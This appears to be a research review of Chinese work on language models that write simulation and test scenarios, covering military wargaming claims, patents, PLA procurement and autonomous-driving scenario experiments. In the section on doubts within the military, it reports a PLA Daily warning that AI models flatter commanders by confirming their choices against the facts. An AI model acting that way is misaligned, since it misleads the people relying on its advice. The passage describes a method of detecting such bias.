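| GMT8 Press | Reconstructs 10,000 possibilities | A commander's arrangements, with no number given |
| dev.ua, citing Global Times | Creates 10,000 simulations | The same job, at least |
| Reuters, carried by NDTV | Assesses 10,000 scenarios | The same task, done by a team |

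Creating a scenario means writing a file, reconstructing one probably means rearranging existing parts, and assessing one means working out what would happen in it.

Ten thousand scenarios in 48 seconds is about 208 a second. If the language model wrote each one separately, at 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per scenario, the system would have to produce 208,000 tokens a second. A military scenario would usually be longer than that. At 50 tokens a second per scenario, the system would be writing more than 4,000 scenarios at once. A large computing cluster could do this, but a university team would have little reason to.

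Varying the parameters of one scenario is much easier. The model could write a single scenario for the reconnaissance platoon, with ranges for its departure time, its route, the visibility and the size of the enemy patrol. Ten values for each of these four parameters give 10,000 combinations, which an ordinary program could generate in less than a second. This fits the word "reconstruct" and Reuters' description of scenarios that differ in their variables, terrain and force deployments. It is therefore the most likely reading, but it is an inference from the arithmetic, and no news account gives enough detail to confirm it.

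Assessing the scenarios by simulating them would have taken far more computation. The platoon's mission lasts two hours, so 10,000 runs contain 72 million seconds of events. Finishing them in 48 seconds means running 1.5 million times faster than real time, or 1,500 times faster on each of 1,000 processors. A very simple simulation might run that fast. A scoring formula would be faster still, but it would detect only the problems its designers had built into it.

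The figure for human planners is also doubtful. To get through 10,000 scenarios in 48 hours, they would have to spend about 17 seconds on each. The 48 hours is more probably the time people need to prepare one scenario or a few, which fits GMT8 Press's wording. If so, the comparison is between a carefully written scenario and thousands of variants, and the use of 48 in both figures looks more like a slogan than a measurement.

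The timing is another reason for caution. FDD (2025), a brief from the Washington think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes how the Communist Party heavily promoted DeepSeek after the company released a new model in January 2025. The coverage also contains small errors. GMT8 Press's headline and dev.ua both credit Xi'an University of Technology, a different institution in the same city.

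Journalists can misread this kind of research even when they have the full paper. In January 2024 the *South China Morning Post* reported that a Chinese military laboratory had connected its AI to commercial language models. Shares in Baidu, which makes one of those models, fell 11.5 per cent on the next trading day. In *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* (2024), Pekingnology checked the journal article and found no military AI and no experiment on Baidu's model. Reports on the Xi'an system cite a website and a summary of findings, so readers have less to check.

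The best sign of practical use is GMT8 Press's report that the team and partner companies have completed a simulation system based on AFSIM, a simulation framework developed for the US Air Force. *UAV Combat Simulation Method Based on AFSIM and DoDAF* (2026) uses AFSIM to simulate how drones manoeuvre, search and strike. GMT8 Press names no customer, and the completed system could be a product on sale, a demonstration or a research tool. The team still planned to improve how the system retrieves information and how people supervise it.

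### Patents on simulation and testing

Patent examiners ask whether an idea is new, inventive and capable of practical use, but the inventor doesn't have to build it. A patent therefore shows what an organisation has thought of and wants to protect, but not whether anyone has fielded it.

A simulation company in Nanjing applied in April 2026 for a patent titled *Military simulation knowledge graph generation method based on large language model*. The patent office published the application a month later, but publication does not mean the patent was granted. The application is useful mainly for its description of "trigger drift", a fault in which the simulator loads a generated file normally but actions start at the wrong time, in the wrong order or under the wrong conditions.

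Suppose a platoon is allowed to drive to Hill 12 only while fog covers the road and friendly jamming is active. An ordinary knowledge graph links the drive to the fog and, separately, to the jamming. Later processing may keep both links but lose the rule that both conditions must hold at the same time. The platoon then sets off in fog without jamming, and the simulator reports no error.

The inventors' remedy is to store all the conditions for an action in one joint link, then measure how briefly they coincide. At any time *t*, the link has the value

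*E(t) = a₁(t)^w₁ × a₂(t)^w₂ × …*,

where each *a* is the availability of one condition, taken here as between 0 and 1, and each *w* is its importance. If any necessary condition is absent, the whole product is zero. The method averages *E* over the scenario to get *M*, and divides the highest value of *E* by *M* to get a concentration, *C*. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the final score is

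*S = C × (1 − M)*.

If fog and jamming coincide fully for six minutes of a two-hour scenario and not at all otherwise, *M* is 0.05, *C* is 20 and *S* is 19. If they coincide for an hour, *S* is only 1. A high *S* marks a short overlap that averaging would hide. The method also uses *M* and *C* to split the scenario into a file of starting conditions and a file of timed actions.

This is a sensible response to a real problem, but it depends on the language model reading the source correctly. The method weights each extracted element partly by the model's own confidence, so if the model misreads Hill 12 as Hill 21 with high confidence, the mistake gets a high weight. The application uses "coverage" to mean the share of these joint conditions that match fields in the simulator, weighted by importance. A file could score well on this measure even if the set of tests it belongs to leaves out most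 relevant situations.

*Man-machine interaction testing method and device for intelligent equipment* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) deals more directly with testing, specifically of how well people and intelligent equipment work together. China's patent office granted the patent, which belongs to Qiyuan Laboratory, in May 2026. Its background text mentions command decisions and equipment control alongside industrial robots and traffic systems, so the method could serve military or civilian users.

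The system collects several kinds of data about the interaction, which could include speech, gestures and physiological signals. A model uses this data to estimate the operator's intention and emotion, the state of the task and the quality of the interaction. A scene generator then identifies the type of task, picks a template and sets its parameters. Reinforcement learning, which improves choices through trial and reward, adjusts the difficulty by changing how many tasks the operator faces, how strong the interference is and how much information stays hidden. A language model writes an explanation of the results.

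The scenarios in this design therefore come from templates, and the language model mainly writes the report at the end. Adjusting the difficulty keeps a test from being too easy or impossibly hard, but it makes scores harder to compare. Two control consoles for the drone boat might both score 80 per cent because the better one was given harder tasks. Testers would have to compare the difficulty each console reached, or give both the same fixed set of tests.

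Military patents also cover uses of generative AI other than testing. *Artificial Eyes*, a study by the security company Recorded Future, discusses PLA patent applications for intelligence work. Counting every military patent that mentions a language model would therefore greatly overstate interest in testing.

### What the military has tried to buy

Procurement records are better evidence of demand than patents are, because a buyer has at least planned to spend money. A procurement notice shows what the buyer wanted and an award shows that a supplier won the contract, but neither shows that the product was delivered or worked.

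Reuters found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that indicated the use of DeepSeek and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen model. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an October 2025 analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, found dozens of procurement documents over six months that called for DeepSeek-based tools. The PLA's purchasing platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or about 4.5 million in six months, so these are a tiny share. But most notices are presumably for ordinary goods, and secret purchases would not appear there.

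Few of the uses that Reuters and Jamestown Foundation describe involve simulation. Reuters lists advanced wargame simulations among the projects in the papers, patents and tenders it reviewed, along with robot dogs, drone swarms and command centres. It does not report who or what would write the wargames' scenarios. Much of *China's Military AI Wish List*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is about decision-support systems. A second Reuters investigation, published by AsiaOne as *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), is about training Chinese models on the outputs of American ones.

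Some of the largest purchases could serve almost any purpose. A server that runs DeepSeek, for example, could be used to write test scenarios or to summarise meetings. According to the Jamestown Foundation, Shanxi 100 Trust, a private company that won one of the biggest PLA contracts, earns much of its income from defence orders for AI hardware.

The most detailed recent list comes from a joint report that the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published in November. The report is mainly about American companies that use Chinese models. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarises the military notices that the committees examined.

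| Date | What the military sought | Connection with testing |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM models, from the Chinese developer Zhipu, for an office network | None apparent |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system that would support work with Qwen and DeepSeek | None apparent |
| May 2026 | Comments on running four model families on an isolated network to develop software and AI agents | Possible, but not stated |
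| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen to help with medical records and clinical decisions | None apparent |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek for a cyber range | Close, though the stated use is training |

A cyber range is an artificial computer network where people practise attack and defence. The July notice called for the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", so DeepSeek might act as the attacker in exercises. If it planned its own attacks, it would be creating difficult test cases for the defenders. IANS describes the range as a place for personnel to practise, though engineers could plausibly also use it to look for weaknesses in new software. The committees reported no case of the PLA using the model in a real operation.

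The May request is harder to classify. An agent on an isolated network could prepare simulation files from secret documents, but the buyers may equally have wanted help with routine programming, since software developers often use language models to write tests for their code.

### A virtual battlefield in the Rocket Force

The PLA already uses AI in simulated combat. Zhang, Li and Mao (2026) describe a visit to a brigade of the Rocket Force, which operates China's land-based missiles, in their October *PLA Daily* article *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* ("Using AI Well to Strengthen Combat Power: the 'Virtual Battlefield' Comes Ever Closer to Real Combat").

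In the exercise they watched, an unidentified aircraft approached the brigade's position at an altitude of 1,000 metres. The commander ordered one team to jam it. The group controlling the exercise then announced that the aircraft could resist jamming, and the aircraft kept coming while another team took aim. Troops at a distant site carried out the orders with real equipment while the commander watched on a screen.

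The brigade upgraded its simulator with AI because soldiers complained that the older training felt like a video game. The new system copies the positions of real troops and equipment into the virtual battlefield as they move. It also provides an "intelligent" enemy that fires digital munitions. Instructors used to score partly by impression, but the system now analyses the training data to show which team reacted slowly.

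Mixing real troops with a virtual enemy resembles parallel testing, and a military tester could probably adapt the system. But the exercise evaluated soldiers, and Zhang and colleagues do not report that AI wrote any of it. The one complication they describe in detail, the aircraft's resistance to jamming, came from the group controlling the exercise. They do not explain what kind of AI runs the virtual enemy. It could be a language model, a program trained by reinforcement learning or a set of rules.

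The article appeared in a newspaper that promotes the PLA's achievements, alongside a commentary urging soldiers to master AI. The article is reasonable evidence that the brigade has such a system, but weaker evidence that the system makes training more realistic, since the praise comes from the journalists and the brigade's members.

### Doubts within the military

Liu (2026), in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, reports that a *PLA Daily* article in June also warned that AI models tend to tell users what they want to hear, even when the facts are against it. The article called this a "severe threat" to military decisions and included operational wargaming among the areas at risk. A model might confirm a choice that a commander has already made and ignore the alternatives.

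Other military experts have more technical concerns. According to the Jamestown Foundation, evaluations by defence research institutes found that DeepSeek's response times fluctuated and that its results were hard to reproduce when the network was under strain. The institutes also tested it on small samples, which limits how well they could measure its reliability. Thirty trials without a failure, for example, would rule out only failure rates above about 10 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The institutes were testing DeepSeek itself, but their evaluations suggest that some PLA researchers would want much more evidence before trusting it to test other systems.

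The danger of sycophancy would also apply to test scenarios, although Liu's account of the article does not mention them and the article is not an order or a policy. If an officer tells a model that the lookout on Hill 12 should be able to hold its position, the model may generate attacks along the road the lookout watches and none from behind the hill. Testers could check for this by requesting the hardest realistic attack several times, sometimes adding that they expect the lookout to succeed and sometimes that they expect it to fail. If the attacks are consistently easier when the testers say they expect success, the model is fitting the test to their opinions.

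## Vehicle experiments that turn text into runnable scenarios

Chinese researchers have measured how well language models write usable test scenarios for automated cars, and have published their test sets, error rates and failures. The task is like turning the reconnaissance platoon's orders into a simulator file, but each description is usually only a sentence or two long.

### Text2Scenario

The most detailed of these papers is *Text2Scenario* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at Beihang University and published in a journal in February 2026. The system turns a description into a file in OpenSCENARIO, an industry format, and runs it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator.

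The language model picks components from a six-layer library, and an ordinary program assembles them into the file. The last column shows plausible choices for the sentence "A truck cuts in during heavy rain."

| Layer | Components in the library | Possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Road | Junction types, number of lanes | Two lanes |
| Traffic facilities | Road markings, signs | Broken line |
| Temporary changes | Cones, warning signs | None |
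| Other road users | Type, position, behaviour | Truck, on the left, changes lane |
| Climate | Weather, its strength, time of day | Rain, strong, daytime |
| Car under test | Type, position, route | Car, right lane, straight on |

The prompt contains the library, two worked examples and an instruction to reason in steps. This helps with meanings that the text only implies. In an "unprotected left turn", for instance, the turning vehicle has to give way, but the model may choose "decelerate" instead of "yield". The model then checks its choices against the description and the library's wording, since the program could fail to match "straight forward" with the library's "go forward". The system generates ten answers this way and keeps the most common one.

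The program sets the weather and road first because later choices depend on them. It then adds the markings, the car under test and the other vehicles. A simulator cannot execute "cut in" as a single command, so the language model breaks it into actions, such as accelerating, changing lane, cruising and slowing down. The program fetches prewritten code for each action and uses CARLA's autopilot to drive the truck for the rest of its route.

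#### Accuracy and failures

Cai and colleagues used 92 descriptions, of which 23 came from the US road safety agency, 17 came from China's new-car assessment programme, and 52 were written by testing experts. They left out official scenarios that the simulator could not handle. Varying the settings produced 368 scenarios, an average of four per description, so the tests are not all independent.

| Author of the scenario | Elements correct | Files that ran | Average time |
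|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 92% | 87% | 55 s |
| Yi-34B-Chat, a Chinese model | 88% | About 83% | 130 s |
| GPT-3.5 | 80% | About 67% | 15 s |
| Four human experts | Not reported | Nearly all | Over 600 s |

The two approximate figures are calculated from the paper's ablation study, which removes parts of the system to measure what each contributes. The main text can be read as giving success rates of 5.47 per cent for Yi and 20.21 per cent for GPT-3.5, but those numbers fit the other results only if they are the margins by which GPT-4 was ahead.

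GPT-4 identified traffic signs perfectly but got other vehicles' forward behaviour, such as yielding or accelerating, right only 74 per cent of the time. When a vehicle was supposed to cut in from a lane of stationary traffic, a model sometimes generated the vehicle but left out the stationary traffic. Some files failed to load because the model chose a component that was not in the library. Others stopped partway through because their settings were individually valid but contradicted each other.

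Cai and colleagues summarise GPT-4's performance as 80.3 per cent, the share of files that ran multiplied by the average accuracy of the elements. The share of scenarios that were entirely right must be lower, at most about 74 per cent, because that was the accuracy of the worst element. If mistakes in the 17 elements were independent, only about 22 per cent of the descriptions would have produced scenarios with no mistakes. Mistakes probably cluster in difficult descriptions, which would put the true figure somewhere between the two.

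Fifteen students watched videos of 23 randomly chosen scenarios and rated them, on average, 0.97 out of 1 for matching the text and 0.95 for sensible driving. According to an appendix, however, experts adjusted the generated parameters by hand to make the vehicles interact properly. The ratings therefore probably reflect this manual work in part, and the 55 seconds do not appear to include it.

In the ablation study, careful prompting helped weaker models most. GPT-4's combined score rose from 0.548 with a basic prompt to 0.803 with the full process, while Yi's rose from 0.109 to 0.734.

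### A short language and a parser

In *Simulation Test Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving Based on Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) train a model for the task instead of relying on prompts. They come from three companies and the Equipment Industry Development Center of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The center's involvement shows official interest in the method, but not official approval of its scenarios.

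According to Chen and colleagues, an engineer needs two to three hours to write a scenario in OpenSCENARIO 2.0, and then has to debug it. Like the Beihang method for equipment models, their method gives the language model little to write. The model produces only a short three-part description of the road, the vehicles and people on it, and the environment. A conventional parser program then expands this into the full file.

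They fine-tuned DeepSeek-7B, a Chinese model, using low-rank adaptation. This leaves each original matrix of weights, *W*, unchanged and learns a small correction:

*W′ = W + BA*

*B* is tall and narrow, and *A* is short and wide. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With the rank of 8 that Chen and colleagues used, *B* and *A* together contain 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. The team worked with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end consumer card can provide.

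#### What the parser prevents

The short language gives the model fewer chances to invent things because the parser supplies the syntax. Fine-tuning also teaches the model what kind of answer to give. When Chen and colleagues described a truck forcing its way across a snowy road, the original model gave safe-driving advice, while the fine-tuned model wrote a scenario.

The parser also checks the scenario against the map, lowering speeds that exceed the limit and turning round vehicles that face the wrong way. It does this even when the tester asked for the violation. If a tester requests a car doing 200 km/h where the limit is 120, the parser changes the speed to 120. This is a serious drawback, since an automated car should be able to handle hazards such as speeding and wrong-way drivers. A better parser would check whether the violation was deliberate.

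Even short output can contain invented details, as the snow example shows. The description mentioned a city road, snow and a truck ahead that suddenly moved right. The model added an 80 km/h limit, a crossroads, a no-U-turn sign and daylight. It also described the user's car as both alongside and following. The truck's starting lane looks like a misprint for "right lane", and a truck moving right from there could leave the road.

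#### How good the evidence is

The team trained the model on 10,348 examples and validated it on 3,274. The output scored 99.89 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how closely a text's wording matches a reference answer. A score this high suggests that the validation examples closely resembled the training ones. The team supplied both sets, and the paper does not explain how the team kept reworded versions of the same scenario from appearing in both.

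Engineers at Saimo, the company the model is named after, rated the scenarios' logic between 8 and 10 out of 10 and found that work that used to take two hours now took a little over ten seconds. Chen and colleagues call this a third-party evaluation, but Saimo is one of the companies behind the method. They do not report what share of the files ran. They acknowledge that the model cannot yet generate extreme scenarios and that its coverage is inadequate.

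### Jilin University's framework

Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Simulation Testing Method for Intelligent Vehicle Based on Large Language Model*, give the model more tasks but less control over the numbers. Their fine-tuned version of ChatGLM3-6B, another Chinese model, answers questions about testing, sets up scenarios, runs them in CARLA and writes a report, while conventional programs choose the exact values and calculate the scores.

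In one task, the model had to prepare tests for an automatic emergency braking system. It found four suitable types of test in its knowledge base and dropped the one with a pedestrian, because the test platform simulated only two cars on a straight road. It then selected the parameters and called a program to combine their values.

For a stationary car ahead, the program produced 13 scenarios with full "coverage", meaning that every value appears at least once. The list contains 13 speeds, 9 distances and 6 rain intensities, which could form 702 combinations. In one scenario, the car under test is travelling at 80 km/h, 25 metres behind the stationary car, in rain falling at 60 millimetres per hour. Even on a dry road, with hard braking at 8 metres per second squared and no delay, it would need about 31 metres to stop. If 25 metres is the starting distance, no braking system could avoid the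 collision, so the scenario can only test how much a system reduces the impact.

Zhu and colleagues ran each generation task 100 times and reported a success rate for each stage. The percentages correspond to whole numbers of runs if each stage counts only the runs that passed the previous one. That gives these totals:

| Task | Full framework | Original model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Produce a set with the required coverage | 85 of 100 | 5 of 100 |
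| Produce the requested number of critical scenarios | 74 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

For the second task, only 11.2 per cent of the scenarios that the original model labelled critical were critical in simulation. The model also sometimes replaced part of a list with an ellipsis. These results are good evidence for using a language model to choose the tools and leaving the calculations to the tools.

Reporting was less reliable. When the framework tested two braking systems, 80 per cent of its reports on one and 82 per cent on the other were accurate. The model sometimes wrote a report without using the test data, and the team had to screen these out.

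The evidence on question answering is weaker. Zhu and colleagues compared four models on 1,000 questions and had ten specialists and GPT-3.5 grade the answers. GPT-3.5's grades counted as much as those of all ten specialists combined, even though it was one of the four models being graded.

### Newer studies and outside checks

*PCASim* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar system developed at Shandong University. DeepSeek-V3 writes a structured description, which a further step turns into Python code for a simulator. The system's average quality score was 80.17, which fell to 71.33 without a check against the original text and to 70.83 without voting among several answers. These results support the Beihang finding that checking and voting both help, but they come from only six test scenes and a simulator with simplified vehicle movement.

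*Chat2Scenic* (Gao, Miao and colleagues, 2026), from the Technical University of Munich, provides a harder test, with 123 descriptions taken mostly from crash data and international vehicle regulations. Its own system produced runnable scenarios for 76.42 per cent of them. ChatScene, which assembles stored pieces of code much as Text2Scenario does, did so for 30.08 per cent. Text2Scenario was not tested, but the result suggests that a library of stored code can work much less well on descriptions its builders did not choose.

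Gao and colleagues' system also performed far worse with Chinese models, reaching 15.44 per cent with the best version of Qwen and 14.63 per cent with the best version of DeepSeek. The published prompt experiments used Google's Gemini, so the Chinese models might do better with prompts designed for them. For the scenarios that ran, human evaluators gave even the best system only 58.16 per cent for moving and static objects, compared with 90.65 per cent for roads. Text2Scenario had a similar weakness.

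Success rates also depend on how success is defined. *David vs. Goliath* (2025) describes a small fine-tuned Chinese model whose scripts compiled 99.9 per cent of the time but produced a valid simulation only 58.7 per cent of the time. A working script can also fail on a different map or simulator version.

Few outsiders can repeat these experiments. *STADA* (2026), which presents a method for testing driving agents, found that most tools that generate scenarios from text had no public or fully working version. One Chinese exception may be the system in *Realistic Corner Case Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Lu, Ma and Wang, 2026), which has public code.

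### From a sentence to numbers

A scenario can follow its description exactly and still be easy, difficult or impossible. "A truck cuts in during heavy rain" does not specify either vehicle's speed, the gap between them or the condition of the road. It also leaves open which side the truck comes from and whether it is a pickup or an articulated lorry. Both invented versions below fit this description.

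| Parameter | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car under test | 90 km/h | 90 km/h |
| Speed of the truck | 72 km/h | 54 km/h |
| Gap after the truck cuts in | 30 m | 20 m |
| Rain | 20 mm per hour | 100 mm per hour |
| Friction between tyres and road | 0.7 | 0.4 |

If the car only brakes, the deceleration it needs to avoid the truck is

*a = v² / [2(d − vt)]*,

where *v* is the difference in speed, *d* is the gap and *t* is the delay before braking. With a delay of one second, the first version requires 0.5 metres per second squared, which is barely noticeable. The second requires 5.

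A car's maximum deceleration on a level road, in metres per second squared, is roughly the friction coefficient multiplied by 9.8. In the second version the limit is 3.9, so the car hits the truck however good its software is. With a friction coefficient of 0.7, the limit would be 6.9 and the car could stop in time. A generator that shows rain but keeps the friction of a dry road would therefore change the result. Text2Scenario made a similar mistake in a scenario about losing control in the rain, which evaluators scored low because it left out the road's reduced friction and showed too little water.

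Ambiguity arises both when the system picks a label and when it converts that label into a number. Text2Scenario's library describes rain as strong, medium or weak, and the system must then convert "strong" into a CARLA setting. Cai and colleagues also found that two descriptions with the same meaning can produce different scenarios. If a description omits the weather, Gao and colleagues' system defaults to clear weather at noon. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) similarly concludes that prompting remains sensitive to ambiguous language and takes expertise to do well.

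Testers can handle much of this ambiguity by expressing unclear values as ranges. The sentence then becomes a logical scenario, with truck speeds from 54 to 72 km/h and friction from 0.4 to 0.7. The Jilin framework comes closest to this approach because it retrieves ranges from its knowledge base. An expert still needs to approve the ranges, and the log should record which values came from the description and which from the system.

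### Saved labour and undiscovered faults

The experiments give good evidence that these systems save work. GPT-4 was about eleven times faster than the Beihang experts, but a fair comparison has to include repairs and checking. If an engineer spent ten minutes repairing each file that fails and two minutes checking every scenario, the average time would rise from 55 seconds to a little over four minutes, still less than half the experts' time. Extensive manual adjustment would reduce the saving further.

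An executability rate of 87 per cent is high enough for drafting, since running the files in the simulator usually identifies the ones that fail. But the rate comes from tests using one team's own library and selected descriptions, and the Munich results show that rates can be much lower elsewhere.

There is no comparable evidence that generated scenarios reveal more real faults. Cai and colleagues ran four driving systems through the 368 scenarios and counted 533 violations, made up of 205 broken traffic rules, 150 collisions and 178 timeouts. Some of the timeouts may have occurred because the software linking the driving system Apollo to CARLA lost its connection. Many violations could also share one cause. For example, a system that cannot recognise motorcycles may fail whenever one appears.

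More importantly, the Beihang team did not run the same four systems through any other set of tests. Experts might have found as many faults with 368 scenarios of their own, or even with 50. A fair comparison would give each method the same number of runs or hours and count distinct faults. It should also include a simple baseline, such as the random placement of vehicles used in the STADA experiments, in one case with ten times as many vehicles. In a review from Tongji University, Xiong, Feng and colleagues (2026) credit learning-based methods, including language models, with high realism and broad coverage. The three main experiments here do not establish either advantage over older methods, and the methods they test mostly convert requests into scenarios rather than search for situations in which a system fails.

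### What could carry over to military equipment

Having a model write something short and a program do the exact work should also work well for military simulation, because the advantage is not specific to driving. A military simulator would still need its own library and parser. The models adapted by Chen and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues could also suit secret networks, because they have only six or seven billion parameters and an organisation can run them on its own computers. Text2Scenario, by contrast, called outside models over the internet. Checking the output against the source text and voting among several answers should help with military texts too.

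The success rates are much less likely to carry over to combat simulation. Car researchers can draw on published catalogues of dangerous situations, a common file format, detailed lane maps and years of recorded traffic and accidents. General language models were also trained on a great deal of public writing about driving. Army texts are secret and inconsistent, and a place name such as Hill 12 may appear on only one exercise map. A combat simulation scenario is also far longer than these driving descriptions, and its sentences depend on one another.

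Traffic rules also help turn text into runnable scenarios. A model can infer who should yield because the law specifies it, and a parser can recognise a car facing the wrong way. A military parser could enforce physical limits, such as the steepest slope a vehicle can climb, but rules based on the enemy's usual tactics might exclude surprising cases, as a filter like SGCAD's can.

The results should therefore transfer better to some military equipment than to the platoon. A drone boat in peacetime has charts, recorded ship tracks and international collision regulations, so its encounter with the fishing vessel in fog is fairly close to a traffic problem. In wartime, the same boat may meet vessels that deliberately break those regulations, and a model would have few records from which to learn their behavior.

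## Experiments that generate adversarial cases

An adversarial generator uses the results of earlier tests to choose scenarios in which the system under test is likely to fail. Chinese researchers have tried language models in this role, mostly to test automated cars but also to test groups of simulated agents and a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft.

### Hard cases and impossible ones

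The generator's task is an optimisation problem:

*choose x to maximise H(x), subject to x being physically possible, p(x) ≥ p₀ and A(x) = 1*.

Here *x* is a scenario, and *H(x)* measures the harm the system under test causes or the rules it breaks. *p(x)* is how likely the scenario is in reality, and *p₀* is the lowest likelihood testers will accept. *A(x)* is 1 if a competent driver could have avoided the failure and 0 otherwise.

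An invented example shows why the constraints matter. A truck cuts in front of a car travelling 10 metres per second faster. Car A starts braking after half a second and car B after one second, and both can brake at up to 6.9 metres per second squared.

| Gap after the truck cuts in | Braking A needs | Braking B needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 2.0 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² | Neither crashes |
| 15 m | 5.0 m/s² | 10.0 m/s² | Only B crashes |
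| 8 m | 16.7 m/s² | Crashes before braking | Both crash |

Only the test with a 15-metre gap shows that B reacts too slowly. But B hits the truck at 5.6 metres per second in that test and at 10 metres per second when the gap is 8 metres, so a search for the hardest impact would select the 8-metre test. Good and bad software both crash in the 8-metre test, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

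In *From Attacks to Curricula*, Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026) at Tongji University in Shanghai and the Hong Kong Polytechnic University build avoidability into the generator. They call a scenario solvable if at least one driving policy could get through it safely. Nobody can try every policy, so they judge solvability with a rule-based expert driver that perceives everything and knows where the other vehicles will go. They then fine-tune the generator to prefer scenarios that the expert survives, using direct preference optimisation, which SGCAD also uses for carrier incidents.

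Fine-tuning cut the number of unsolvable trajectories from 606 to 20. The published percentages imply a total of about 15,360 trajectories, so only 4 per cent were unsolvable before fine-tuning. That share still matters because a search for the most dangerous trajectory in each scene will tend to pick unsolvable ones. The scenarios stayed dangerous, with an average minimum time to collision of 0.58 seconds both before and after fine-tuning. However, the expert is an imperfect test of whether a trajectory is solvable. It has information about the future, so it can avoid crashes that a real driver could not, and its fixed rules may make it crash where a better driver would not.

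In *KG-ASG*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) at Sun Yat-sen University focus on the attacking vehicles. They warn of "false attack success", in which a generator causes a collision by, for example, making an attacking vehicle leave the road. They measured the effect of requiring attackers to obey traffic rules, physical limits or both.

| Constraints | Successful attacks | Excess acceleration | Excess sideways acceleration | Left the road |
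|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2% | 58.8% | 25.4% | 7.4% |
| Traffic rules | 92.6% | 89.8% | 20.0% | 0.8% |
| Physical limits | 84.4% | 13.0% | 19.4% | 0.2% |
| Both | 92.4% | 13.0% | 19.4% | 0.2% |

Most of the attacks therefore did not depend on breaking the rules. Wang and colleagues describe the constraints as hard gates, but many violations remain with both in place, so the gates are presumably looser than the measures in the table. Adding traffic rules to the physical limits also raised the success rate. An extra constraint cannot make the best available attack stronger, so the settings probably differed in some other way.

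These constraints do not guarantee that the car can escape. KG-ASG picks one vehicle to cause the collision and up to two more to block the car's way out, so an attack can be legal and physically possible but still unavoidable. A simple remedy is to remove such cases afterwards. *Automated and Complete Generation of Traffic Scenarios at Road Junctions* (2024) excluded 141 of 3,730 runs for this reason.

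Requiring attackers to behave in likely ways also tends to reduce the number of failures. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) compares a generator based on natural human driving with one optimized only for danger. The second challenged the car more often, but its attackers accelerated and steered over much wider ranges, which made the test less realistic.

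### Propose, run, read the result, revise

Xu, Pei and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Critical Testing Scenarios for Decision-Making Policies*, give the clearest account of a language model in a search loop. Their system, LLMTester, was developed at Tsinghua University and works as follows:

1. A program picks an existing scenario, called a seed, from a database.
2. The language model reads the seed, the limits on each parameter, some simple human advice and examples of bad attempts. It predicts what will happen, plans a change and writes a new scenario.
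3. The simulator runs the system under test in the new scenario and scores its performance.
4. The program saves promising scenarios as new seeds and adds bad attempts, with reasons, to later prompts.

The program favours seeds for which a small change makes a large difference. It measures this sensitivity as

*sensitivity = |r₁ − r₂| / |Δ|*,

where *r₁* and *r₂* are the system's scores before and after a random change of size *|Δ|*. If a change of size 2 cuts the score from 90 to 50, the sensitivity is 20.

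An attempt is bad if it makes the task much easier, strays too far from the seed, breaks a constraint or cannot be solved. In the aircraft task, a scenario consists of four numbers: the speed of the aircraft under test, the intruder's two coordinates and the intruder's direction. One rejected attempt in a sample prompt puts the intruder 500 metres west and 850 metres south of the aircraft under test. The distance between them is 986 metres, just under the 1,000-metre minimum, which probably explains the label "invalid or not solvable".

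Language models are bad at small numerical adjustments. A model asked to change 1.5 is more likely to answer 1 or 2 than 1.7. When a seed is already close to failure, LLMTester therefore skips the language model and makes a small random change.

Xu and colleagues compared LLMTester with MDPFuzz, an earlier program that randomly changes seeds. To measure diversity, they divided the range of each measurement into intervals and counted the distinct combinations of intervals, or states, that occurred during the failures.

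| System under test | Tests | Failures, MDPFuzz | Failures, LLMTester | States, MDPFuzz | States, LLMTester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 3,000 | 56 | 150 | 43 | 43 |
| Two-legged walker | 2,000 | 92 | 197 | 1,468 | 2,033 |
| Car trained by trial and reward | 2,000 | 80 | 297 | 1,657 | 6,522 |
| Car trained by imitation | 2,000 | 129 | 198 | 4,012 | 6,398 |
| Three cooperating agents | 2,000 | 111 | 180 | 872 | 1,448 |

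LLMTester found more failures than MDPFuzz in all five tasks, which is good evidence that the loop works in varied settings. MDPFuzz was a weak baseline in at least one task, though, since it did worse than random testing on the aircraft. LLMTester used GPT-4o-mini, a small American model. In the two tasks where the team also tried GLM-4-Air, a Chinese model, it found fewer failures than GPT-4o-mini but still more than MDPFuzz. The English prompts probably put GLM-4-Air at a disadvantage.

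### Choosing and steering the attacker

*LLM-attacker* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a program that selects which vehicles in recorded traffic should threaten the car under test. All four researchers work at Tongji University, and Tong Nie is also at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The model, the 8-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3.1, writes a first program, is given the rate at which the selected vehicles cause a collision, then suggests improvements and rewrites the code.

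A separate traffic model proposes paths for each attacker. In simplified form, the system picks the path with the highest value of

*likelihood of the path × chance of a collision*.

A path with a likelihood of 0.30 and a collision chance of 0.2 scores 0.06. A more dangerous but less natural path, with a likelihood of 0.05 and a collision chance of 0.9, scores 0.045 and so ranks below it. This scoring discourages strange behaviour but does not rule it out.

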